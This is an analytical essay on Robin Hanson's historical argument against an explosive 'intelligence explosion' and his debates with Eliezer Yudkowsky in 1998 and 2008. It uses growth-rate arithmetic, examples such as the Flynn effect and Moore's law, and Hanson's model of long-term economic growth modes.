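# Robin Hanson's argument that past aids to intelligence never caused explosive self-improvement

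## What Hanson argued, and what he was answering

The economist Robin Hanson used a historical argument to dispute the idea that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would do so explosively. He argued that people have long been making themselves more capable through schooling, better ways of thinking and, lately, computers. Each gain made them better able to find the next, yet progress did not become explosive. Hanson made the argument in 1998 in reply to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and returned to it ten years later in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who had also opposed him in 1998.

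Hanson's argument is easy to misread without the distinction economists make between level and growth rate. The level of an economy, or of a mind, is how much it can do at a given moment. The growth rate is how fast that amount is rising. The doubling time, or how long the amount takes to double, is another way to express it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows at 3 percent, so that it doubles about every 23 years. An invention that raises output by half overnight takes it to 150. If growth then continues at 3 percent, the economy has gained about 14 years of ordinary growth, but its doubling time has not changed. Another invention might leave output at 100 and raise growth to 6 percent, which would hardly show in the first year. After fifty years, though, the economy with the overnight gain produces about 660 units and the one with faster growth about 1,840. Hanson accepts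 that a few inventions raised the growth rate, but he denies that any of them produced the sudden leap in level that the people he was answering expected from machines.

### Good and Vinge

The expectation of explosive self-improvement goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

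Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted Good's passage. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge called the event the Singularity because it was the point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

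Vinge based his reasoning about speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tries things out in the world itself, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would bring a similar jump in speed, and they would also work on creating yet more intelligent machines, "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge wrote of what might have happened a month or two, or a day or two, after the start, and of developments arriving in the next century that people had thought were a million years away.

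In the essay, Vinge included routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. He argued that every improvement in people's access to information, or ability to pass it on, was "in some sense" already an increase over natural intelligence, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. This matters for Hanson's argument because, if ordinary aids to intelligence (inventions and practices that help people think, learn or remember) count as steps toward superhuman intelligence, their effects so far are evidence about where further steps will lead.

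### The discussion of 1998

Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one claim for long. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the concept for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen people wrote comments, including Hanson and Yudkowsky. Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to each commenter, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could continue the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. In 2013, the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted eight of the comments, including Hanson's, as a chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues under the same title.

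Hanson's comment identifies two claims in Vinge's work: that smarter entities produce still smarter ones faster, and that the resulting beings would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson's historical argument concerns only the first, but Vinge's replies dealt mostly with the second. On speed, Vinge held to the analogy with evolution and in mid-September, unprompted, rated a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. But Vinge also reduced the concept to the statements that superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years and that progress after it would be harder to understand, neither of which specifies a speed. Hanson conceded. Vinge believed the claim about speed but did not wish to defend it at length, which is partly why Yudkowsky, who did, became Hanson's main opponent.

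Hanson begins his comment by granting that within a century there will probably be a wider variety of minds, including uploads, which are working copies of particular human brains run on computers. He also grants that there might well be spurts of economic growth as people find the easy modifications to such minds, and as the supply of "human" workers stops depending on how fast humans reproduce.

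### An engineer who gets 1 percent smarter

Hanson observes that some readers picture the claim about speed as a single engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter. This picture assumes that intelligence multiplies productivity, so that a smarter engineer with the same other resources does the same mental work in less time. It also assumes that each 1 percent improvement is exactly as hard as the last. If both assumptions hold, intelligence goes to infinity within a finite time.

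Hanson left out the arithmetic, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the first step takes a month. If every later step needs the same amount of work, each takes about 1 percent less time than the one before, and the durations in months form the series 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² and so on. The series sums to 101, so infinitely many steps fit into 101 months, or eight years and five months.

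Now suppose each step requires 1 percent more work than the last. The engineer's productivity rises at the same rate, so every step takes a month, and intelligence grows by a steady 1 percent a month indefinitely. If each step requires 2 percent more work than the last, it takes about 1 percent longer. Intelligence then rises by roughly the same absolute amount each month, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the previous one.

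| Rise in work per 1% step | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 25 | 13 | Infinite by month 101 |
| 0.5% | 59 | 42 | 30 | Infinite by month 202 |
| 1% | 70 | 70 | 70 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2% | 100 | 200 | 398 | Growth rate keeps falling |

The infinities stand for a process that speeds up until some limit outside the model stops it. Readers need not take them literally, and Vinge told several of the commentators that the word "singularity" did not mean that anything became infinite.

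Hanson objects that the hidden assumption is probably false, because people make the easiest improvements first and the task gets harder as those run out. This is surely right, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. In the half-percent case, the steps keep getting harder without end, yet the explosion still happens, in twice the time. To prevent it, difficulty has to rise at least as fast as ability. Starting with the easiest improvements doesn't guarantee that, so the argument depends on evidence about how steeply difficulty rises.

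Hanson had seen this two years earlier. In November 1996 Yudkowsky argued on the same list that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, and wrote, "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson answered that this depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter scales with intelligence. The task might get harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement, he said, and people knew far too little to rule that out. Yudkowsky (1996), *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quotes this answer in full. Yudkowsky replied with a series like the one above, but with doublings of computer power in place of the one-percent steps in Hanson's engineer example. If computer power doubles every two years of the researchers' own time, and the researchers are themselves computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so the whole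 series takes four years. This again assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, which was the point in dispute.

In 1996, Hanson held that nobody knew how difficulty scales. In his 1998 comment, he went further and offered four pieces of experience as a guide to the answer.

### Students, factory workers, IQ scores and chip designers

Hanson's first example is students, who get smarter as they learn and also learn how to learn. Their improvement doesn't explode, though this is the kind of loop that is supposed to cause an explosion. Teachers put the most valuable concepts first in the curriculum, and the productivity value of further schooling eventually falls. A student is much like Hanson's imagined engineer, except that someone else has already chosen a good order for the steps.

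Factory workers also become more productive with practice, but typically ever more slowly, "following a power law". In a power law of this kind, each doubling of the number of units a worker has made cuts the time per unit by the same fraction. If the fraction is a fifth (again an invented figure), a job that takes 100 hours the first time takes 80 the second, 64 the fourth and 51 the eighth. A faster worker gets more practice in a day, but with these numbers that feedback is far too weak to prevent the slowdown. Speed rises roughly with the square root of the total hours worked, so doubling it takes a little over four times as many hours.

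For the world as a whole, Hanson turned to the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Hanson attributed it to the world learning better ways to think and teach. A population that thinks better should also be better at finding ways to think, so scores should have risen faster and faster if the loop were explosive, but they rose steadily. Hanson (2000) cited the effect again in *Re: Intelligence increase*, after another member of the list suggested that nobody could say how hard it is to get smarter. Hanson replied that there were data on this and that the graph looked linear.

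The Flynn effect is weaker evidence than it may appear. An IQ score shows where a person falls in a population's distribution of scores. It does not measure ability in units that can be added or multiplied, so equal gains in points from decade to decade need not be equal gains in the power to solve problems, let alone to improve minds. The straight-line rise in scores therefore rules out a dramatic runaway in the abilities the tests cover, but it is little help in determining which row of the table the world was in.

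The last example is the best of them, because the product of the work goes back into the work. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip, and with it computing power for a given price, doubles about every two years. Hanson wrote that computers and communications had been making engineers much "smarter" for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated: "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder." Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, wrote on the list that one chip helps to design a faster chip, which helps to design the next. He doubted that engineers could have built the chips of the day without earlier chips, at least not in two years. He expected such a loop to give exponential growth but saw no reason why it should be explosive.

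"Steady" means something different for chips than for IQ. IQ scores rose by a similar number of points each decade, while computing power rose by a similar percentage, which adds up to an enormous increase over several decades. Its growth rate stayed steady, as it does for the imagined engineer whose work gets 1 percent harder with each 1 percent gain. This is compatible with the design aids having been indispensable, since the doublings might well have slowed without them. The 1998 comment has no figures on how many engineers it took to keep up the pace.

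Hanson had already appealed to experience of this kind in September 1996, in a thread on whether superintelligences would bother to colonise space. When someone wrote that positive feedback in intelligence was unprecedented, Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* that research feeding back into education is an example of it. Hanson added that people learn more and get better at learning, and their understanding grows without exploding. A day earlier, Hanson had drawn a comparison with the world economy, which people understand in outline and can improve, though good changes are hard to find and each usually brings a minor gain. Hanson allowed that if human minds were rather badly designed, there might be a long run of big, easy gains.

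Hanson also discussed a deliberate attempt at self-improvement in *Self-Augmetatation Teams* (1996; the spelling is the original's). By Hanson's account, Douglas Engelbart's group at the research institute SRI invented the mouse, windows and the first full hypertext publishing system while trying to take off by augmenting itself. Hanson thought this was probably the most successful attempt of its kind, but still a disappointment, because the group turned inward and built tools that others found too much trouble to learn. This is rather weak evidence about how difficult self-improvement is, since the tools' failure to spread in their original form leaves open how much more capable the group itself became.

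### A jump in output or a faster rate of growth

Hanson next tries reading Vinge as making a claim about economic growth. He defended this measure in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998), replying to Yudkowsky, who said he did not care about economic growth and spoke of minds with a billion times human power. Hanson objected that machines already beat people by such factors at arithmetic. He argued that what counts is the ability to solve real problems, that the natural measure of this ability is the income a thinker can command, and that growth rates are a natural way to say how soon things will happen.

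On this reading, the inference from "smarter" to "ever faster" fails, or at least needs an argument that no one has given. Hanson says the large economic literature on growth gives little support to any simple relation between growth rates and either intelligence or processor clock speed. Being smarter, or having a faster clock, reduces the time that various calculations take. This lowers the cost of certain kinds of production once, so world output jumps once and growth may then continue as before, as in the example of the economy that went from 100 to 150 overnight. In *What is Intelligence?*, Hanson (1996) had predicted the same pattern for minds that can alter their own hardware, with a big one-time jump in raw speed followed by diminishing returns as people found most of the easy speedups.

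Hanson (1998) based this argument on two historical facts, which he posted to the list on 7 September in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, rates of progress rose greatly although the processors involved, human brains, ran no faster. Over the last century, computers became much faster, but rates of progress did not rise much. Finney (1998), a regular contributor to the list, answered that computers might have done too small a share of the world's thinking to affect the figures, and that this would change in a few decades. This is a fair reply, because a tool that does a thousandth of the work can become much faster with little effect on the total. Hanson partly accepted it. He said that if total computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at the same rate, the economy might double every two years or so, but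 he was not sure that even this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

The argument about one-time jumps still faces a difficulty, because some of the calculations people would do faster are research, and growth comes from research. Hanson concedes in the comment that a bigger world economy may well grow faster than a smaller one, and a one-time gain in intelligence in effect makes the economy bigger. More intelligence could then mean faster growth as well as higher output. But if so, the process has been going on for millennia. Larger and richer populations have long learned faster and grown larger and richer still, and the historical record already includes the resulting acceleration. It is reasonable to expect more of the same, but expecting something far quicker than the record suggests requires a reason why this addition to the world's intelligence differs from earlier ones. Hanson (1996)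 had pressed another list member on this point in *Re: What is Intelligence?*, arguing that feedback comes with all technological and economic growth, even before the industrial revolution, and that the whole issue is the rate.

In a paper that the comment cites, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson considered how much acceleration the record does suggest. He models the world economy as having a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which the only limit is the world's wealth. In the summary in *Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson reads historical trends as pointing to a switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half. A new technology might bring the switch sooner, but it would have to be very broadly applicable and improve almost every form of capital, a demanding condition that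 Hanson did not call impossible.

### Who brought up writing and printing

Hanson's 1998 comment doesn't mention writing, the printing press or libraries, though later readers may associate the argument with them. Yudkowsky (1998) brought writing and the printing press into the list debate, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, as evidence for the other side. He argued that every technological aid to intelligence had sharply shortened the time that progress takes, and asked why anyone should expect a self-improving AI to follow a slow, smooth course. Sullivan, making a different point, said that language, writing, money and law had already let people form something like superhuman intelligences, namely firms, and called paper an important cognitive enhancement.

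Hanson's own lists were different. In 1996 he described computers as one research tool among many, no more helpful to research than cars and air conditioning. On 17 September 1998 he asked Yudkowsky which growth processes would count as fair comparisons, and suggested the evolution of the biosphere, human and animal learning, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and the progress of science, among others. The closest Hanson came to a general statement about aids to intelligence was in a post earlier that month. He wrote that people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago by a six-year-old's definition, which is based on what a person knows and can do, and that much of this intelligence lies in social organisation.

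Hanson agreed that writing and printing, which Yudkowsky had cited, were relevant, but disputed what they showed. To Hanson, history seemed to contain sharp changes in growth rates but hardly any in levels. Even the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans whom Yudkowsky had cited as a sudden breakthrough, did not multiply their numbers a hundredfold in a few years. Hanson allowed that growth might well speed up again, but said this was a long way from "AI gods in a few weeks". In a reply that Hanson quoted in a later post, Yudkowsky said that in every example in the comment, the improvement had gone into something other than the ability that was doing the improving.

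## The reply that earlier inventions never changed the mind that used them

In a summary that Hanson quoted on the list, Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's examples all involve roughly constant intelligence and a total lack of positive feedback. The Flynn effect improves brains, but not evolution, the process that designed them. Moore's law improves computers and chip-design software, but not the engineers' brains. An ability that never changes will work through the easy improvements and then slow down, so on this view it is no surprise that Hanson's examples did not explode.

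Yudkowsky argued that a mind that improves itself would not keep working down the same list of possible improvements. Each gain in intelligence changes which improvements the mind can notice or think of, and so produces "a new prioritized list". This challenges Hanson's premise that people make the easiest improvements first and then run out of them, which holds only while the list stays the same. But Yudkowsky assumes that the new list has enough easy items. A smarter mind might see many more possible improvements and find nearly all of them harder than the last one it made.

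The claim about feedback is too strong. Better ways of thinking help people find still better ones, and chips help engineers design chips. These are feedback loops, though perhaps weak ones. Yudkowsky's point holds only in the narrower sense that none of them involves redesigning the brain. Most of the later argument was about whether that difference matters.

### Vinge and Sullivan

Vinge's own reply to Hanson did little to support Yudkowsky's position, and Vinge hardly discussed speed in it. He admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that people could understand superhuman minds in a general way, and he increasingly found a "more level-headed view" of such minds plausible. In this view, they might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, who unconsciously does a vast amount of sorting and comparing.

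In replying to another commenter, Vinge also raised the possibility that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount. In that case, the whole prospect might fail. A few days later, he ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, just behind a very hard takeoff. His two most likely outcomes were therefore the two extremes, as they would be for Yudkowsky.

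Damien Sullivan, who saw no reason for the loop in chip design to become explosive, also challenged the idea that minds had stayed constant. A brain on its own has to think up possibilities, evaluate them and remember them. Paper takes over much of the remembering, and computers take over much of the evaluating, which they do faster and more accurately than any brain. This leaves the person free to come up with ideas.

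Sullivan in effect counts a person's tools as part of the mind, and by that definition the human mind has changed enormously. Yudkowsky counts only the brain, and in 2008 he narrowed the definition further. When a reader objected that brains grow new cells and rewire themselves, he replied that by constant brains he meant brains that always use the same rules for rewiring. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly, applying it even where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon stop. Whether humanity already improves itself therefore depends largely on the definition, but choosing a definition can't settle how fast an AI would improve.

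### The exchange of 10 September 1998

Yudkowsky used letters to show how three kinds of improvement differ in structure. Evolution improving humans is B improving A. Humans taking control of their own genes would be A improving B, which improves A. An AI rewriting itself would be C improving C, and Yudkowsky expected this to follow a vastly different course from the other two.

Hanson replied that human culture is already a case of the last kind. Cultures can change themselves by choosing to change what adults teach the young, which makes them "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". Unlike genes, culture also passes on what people have learned in their lifetimes. If Hanson is right, a self-improving system has existed for as long as teaching has, and its growth is evidence about the next one.

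Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about writing and printing than it seemed. If each invention shortened the time-scale of progress, as Yudkowsky said, then each raised the growth rate, which fits Hanson's account. These inventions would be evidence for a leap in level within weeks only if an AI differed from them in some further way.

Yudkowsky answered Hanson the same day. He argued that evolution sharply increased human smartness, which then raised culture and population, but that smartness improved neither evolution nor itself. Growth in culture or population was therefore the wrong thing to measure. He wrote self-improvement as the equation y′ = P(y), in which the rate of improvement in y depends on y itself and not on an outside process such as evolution.

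He did not claim to derive a forecast from this. He used the equation only to expose the flaws in other people's analogies, and offered to bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. His forecast came from thinking through his own design for an AI. In his list of predicted steps, the sudden leap to abilities far above human comes after a line he inserted to mark where the guesses began.

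### Lists and ladders

Two weeks later Hanson restated the easiest-first argument in a form that Yudkowsky found more useful. He described an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which will either fail or make it 10 percent better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it has to test more and more of them to find one that works, and those that work take more effort to carry out. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of improving it further.

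Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, welcomed the argument and accepted it for any one level of intelligence. An AI of a given design would have a spurt of ideas and then level off. He added that software that speeds up programs does not become infinitely fast when run on itself. For another spurt to begin, the first must carry the AI to a new level. He compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder, whose arms grow a little at each rung, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. A climber who cannot reach the next rung in the first few tries will not reach it later without a boost from a human.

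In his view, this also explained why human progress looks so steady. A society has many ordinary researchers, some good ones and an occasional genius, so no obstacle lasts forever and no breakthrough keeps building on itself. An AI would have one level of ability throughout, as if every physicist were a Newton and physics stalled until they all became Einsteins.

Hanson (1998), also in *AI big wins*, replied that the same argument applies to changes in the AI's basic architecture. The programmers have a list of ideas for such changes and try the best ones first, so each further improvement may be harder to reach. Yudkowsky's account explains how progress could come in bursts, but it assumes how hard each improvement is to reach, just as Hanson's assumes that the difficulty rises.

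Hanson pressed for a reason to think a breakthrough was plausible, not just possible. In a further *AI big wins* message, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. This is mathematically wrong, and the same message contains a counterexample. Yudkowsky models technological progress under constant intelligence as t′ = t, which has this form and gives ordinary exponential growth.

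The example of the engineer who gets 1 percent smarter at each step covers the cases in between. Steady exponential growth requires difficulty to rise exactly as fast as ability, so Yudkowsky had some reason to doubt that a self-improving AI would grow this way. But if difficulty rises somewhat faster than ability, growth continues at a falling rate, which the equation also allows.

### The protected meta-level

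In June 2008, at the start of the public debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave the argument a more general form in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which Read the Sequences has in a later, edited version. He begins with the optimization process, his term for anything that can hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Almost no arrangement of a car's parts can travel, so a process that reliably produces working cars has a good deal of this power. Natural selection, which produces working animals, also has it, as does human thought.

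Yudkowsky then separates the object level, which is what a process produces, from the meta-level, which is the process itself. For most of the history of life, animals were at the object level and natural selection was at the meta-level. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that produced it, but cats do nothing to improve that cycle. A few products of natural selection, such as cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, did change how it worked, and he notes that biologists divide the history of life around such events.

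In human history, the brain takes the place of natural selection as the protected meta-level, the part that makes improvements but is not itself improved. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, so knowledge accumulates faster and faster, but the brain that makes them has the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls writing and science powerful enough to structure the course of history, and he counts science among the rare changes that reach back to the meta-level and speed up everything afterwards. But he considers their effect on the brain itself "comparatively shallow".

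He supports this by observing that no training can turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, so small differences in brain design must matter more than all the advice people have written on how to think. He adds that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing, so the advice relies on a brain that can already use it. These are good reasons to think that thinking depends mostly on the brain, but they don't show that redesigning the brain is the easiest way to achieve more. People with essentially modern brains also lived for tens of thousands of years without science, which suggests that the shallow additions made a large difference to what those brains could achieve.

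Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could rewrite all of itself would be the first system without a protected level of this kind. It would still depend on its machine code and the laws of physics, but neither of these searches for improvements, and the AI could change everything that did. Smaller changes to the meta-level would not have this effect. He was quite willing to believe that drugs adding five IQ points each would only shorten the economy's doubling time from roughly fifteen years to something like seven.

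### Connecting the output to the input

By December 2008 Yudkowsky had a concrete example of closing the loop, where the product of an AI's work becomes part of the AI. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but if the AI itself uses the old method, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

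He compared this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. A $100 bond paying 10 percent a year earns $100 of interest over ten years if the owner spends each payment. If the owner reinvests the interest at the same rate, the gain is about $159, and the gap keeps widening. In a comment under *sustained strong recursion*, a post from the same debate, he defined "adding a recursion" as replacing an equation y = F(t), where output depends on elapsed time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the current output determines how fast output increases.

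Money reinvested in the bond still grows at only 10 percent a year. Reinvestment turns a fixed annual gain into exponential growth, but anything faster requires returns that improve as the investment gets larger. Yudkowsky therefore needed evidence about returns, which he took from human evolution. If better brains became steeply harder to find, each improvement should have taken natural selection far longer than the one before, assuming roughly constant selection pressure. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that our ancestors did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

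He concluded from this, and from the exponential or slightly faster growth in technology that unchanged brains had achieved, that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. It would improve at a pace humans could follow only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

This is Yudkowsky's most substantial argument against Hanson's claim of rising difficulty, because it appeals to something that happened. It has two weaknesses. First, the steps between species are not equal amounts of intelligence, just as IQ points are not, so the dates cannot establish the shape of the curve. Second, improvements that came easily through natural selection's trial and error might be hard for an engineer, or the reverse. Yudkowsky listed this second possibility himself, as a loophole he thought unlikely.

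Hanson objected to the definition, saying it was an open question which AIs would add a recursion in this sense. Economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth makes another easier, but these loops don't usually cause explosive growth. Better transport, for example, allows more specialised industries, including industries that make better transport. Hanson compared the argument to a business plan in which explosive growth is expected because half of the possible models produce it. Yudkowsky replied that a loop of growth factors is not yet a recursion, because in the transport case the minds doing the inventing stay the same.

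### Whether old regularities still hold

That exchange leaves open whether growth while brains stayed the same can help predict growth once brains change. Hanson relied on what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring its special details. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning the trip in their heads. Hanson argued that new theories are easy to invent, so anyone proposing one for the distant future should first show that it works where there are plenty of data.

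Yudkowsky replied with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and high when inflation was low, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern came from a period when the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. Once the bank stopped, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relation shifted. Lucas concluded that a regularity may depend on something underneath it, and that a forecaster who expects the underlying thing to change has to model it directly.

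For Yudkowsky, the underlying factor is the human brain, which kept the same design and speed throughout the period that Hanson's growth curves cover. He asks whether researchers who thought a million times faster, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds, would still take eighteen months to produce the next generation of computer chips.

The critique is a sound reason to distrust the old curves, but it does not show whether the new ones will be steeper or flatter. Yudkowsky expects them to be steeper because of a separate claim, that faster, larger and better-designed brains would each speed up progress. He concedes that this yields only rough, qualitative predictions and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He also makes a fair complaint that people who use the outside view disagree about which cases are similar. Hanson compares AI with the arrival of farming and industry,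 the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law, and one participant in an online discussion compares it with prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true.

### What an AI would still be unable to rewrite

Hanson made his most direct attack on the protected meta-level before the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft chapter arguing that humans do not improve themselves in the strong sense, because they have never redesigned the brain, whereas an AI could rewrite its code from scratch. In *Two draft papers*, Hanson (2006) replied that the code would be only one part of the larger system that improves the AI, just as genes are the part of natural selection that changes, and culture and beliefs are the part of human progress that changes. He argued that each system has some parts that are harder to change than others, and that Yudkowsky had not explained why the balance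 between them should be so different for an AI.

The reply counts even against the later version of the theory. Yudkowsky is right that machine code and physical law do not look for improvements, but other researchers do, and an AI cannot rewrite those researchers.

Hanson then proposed that growth happens in the largest system whose members can easily share what they learn. Animals share genes within a species, so most of a family's improvements come from the rest of the species. People share ideas through language, so a small group gains more from outsiders than from its own inventions. An AI whose improvements others could copy or buy would be one more contributor to the world's progress. Hanson argued that an AI's ability to share ideas easily with itself would not be enough of an advantage, since people also share ideas with themselves far more easily than with others, and most innovation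 still comes from ideas that pass between people. This assumes that a single AI would produce about as small a share of new ideas as a single person. The argument also concerns where growth happens more than how fast, so the whole economy might grow explosively if it could share an AI's improvements.

In 2008 Hanson added that a system able to change its own meta-level might not know how to change it usefully. Yudkowsky agreed about weak systems, saying that an AI without enough skill would do no better than a chimpanzee rewriting its own brain. His example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, improved a few of them and then stopped making progress. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a more skilled system would find when it looked for improvements, though neither had much evidence. Hanson expected many small ones. In 2010 he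 compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many interdependent details right, and which nobody understands well enough to redesign all at once.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had also argued about this on 10 September 1998. Hanson said that if a few big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. Yudkowsky wrote out five such insights in about a sentence each. He added that the main idea of general relativity fits in two sentences, though understanding them takes years. Those years support Hanson's argument, because people spend them acquiring the many small pieces of knowledge that make the big idea usable.

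## What writing, printing, farming and industry did to growth

In June 2008 Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from vast numbers of small improvements, and that even computers and atomic bombs needed scores of supporting inventions. In his view, world growth follows a steady exponential with some noise, and hardly any single invention visibly changed it. He found perhaps four exceptions, which were animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He called them meta-innovations because they changed how fast other innovations accumulated. Each multiplied that rate by sixty or more within the time the old economy took to double, but at first did little to raise the level of capability. The earliest farmers and industrialists improved faster than their immediate ancestors but were not much more capable.

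Writing, printing and science are not on the list, although they are the inventions that most directly help people think.

### How Hanson measured the growth modes

The figures come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000), which started from the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output. Direct figures go back only a century or two, so De Long worked out earlier output from population estimates, assuming a simple relation between income per person and population growth. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BC. He then looked for the combination of exponential curves that best fit the resulting 54 data points on a logarithmic scale.

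| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

In the model, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how sharp the transition is. When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two. A large value gives an abrupt switch to whichever mode is bigger, and a value near zero gives a slow blend. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which improved farming and drew workers from it. Because the industrial transition is so gradual,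 Hanson treats the doubling time of about 15 years in the late twentieth century as a stage on the way to six years. World growth has not sped up in the quarter-century since, which counts against the six-year figure.

A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 for the first model. Its doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the 58-year mode has no obvious historical meaning. In this version, growth sped up about sixtyfold between farming and the present. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* also gives this lower figure for the speedup so far. Hanson preferred the first model, but the second did better when he fitted both only to data up to 1900. It predicted 35-fold growth in output in the twentieth century, while the first predicted 22-fold and the actual figure was 37-fold.

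Both versions support the claim that growth became enormously faster, but they are much weaker evidence that it was steady between speed-ups. Hanson's series has only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and almost any smooth curve can pass through so few points. The first speed-up in the table also compares brain size with economic output, which Hanson acknowledges are different things.

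### A test of the protected meta-level

Yudkowsky had argued that the deepest changes in history were changes to whatever produces improvements, such as natural selection or the brain. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson reasoned that if this were true, growth should have risen most with natural selection and human culture, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and least with all other inventions.

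Hanson first looked at the fossil record. One list of five dramatic events in it runs from the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago, to the first many-celled animals, 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five are changes of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, and the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable than any of them. Hanson granted that the record is too poor to settle much. A reader objected that humans are quite noticeable in it, since large animals disappeared from North America at roughly the time humans arrived.

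The more recent transitions make a better test. By Hanson's figures, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seems to require that the arrival of humans raised it by far the most. But for that transition Hanson has to compare growth in brain size with growth in population, so we can't tell from his figures whether the increase was larger than the others.

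Hanson's argument about causes is stronger. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. He thought it more plausible that farming began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky also put writing last. He said that farming produced surpluses, which tax collectors took. These surpluses supported governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing.

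Their views on industry were closer than they seemed. Hanson said that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being particularly useful by itself. He guessed that the key was networks of science-like specialists, which needed a larger and denser economy. Data in his growth paper weakly support this guess. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Science matters in both accounts, but Hanson gave more weight to changes in how people shared discoveries than to how each person thought.

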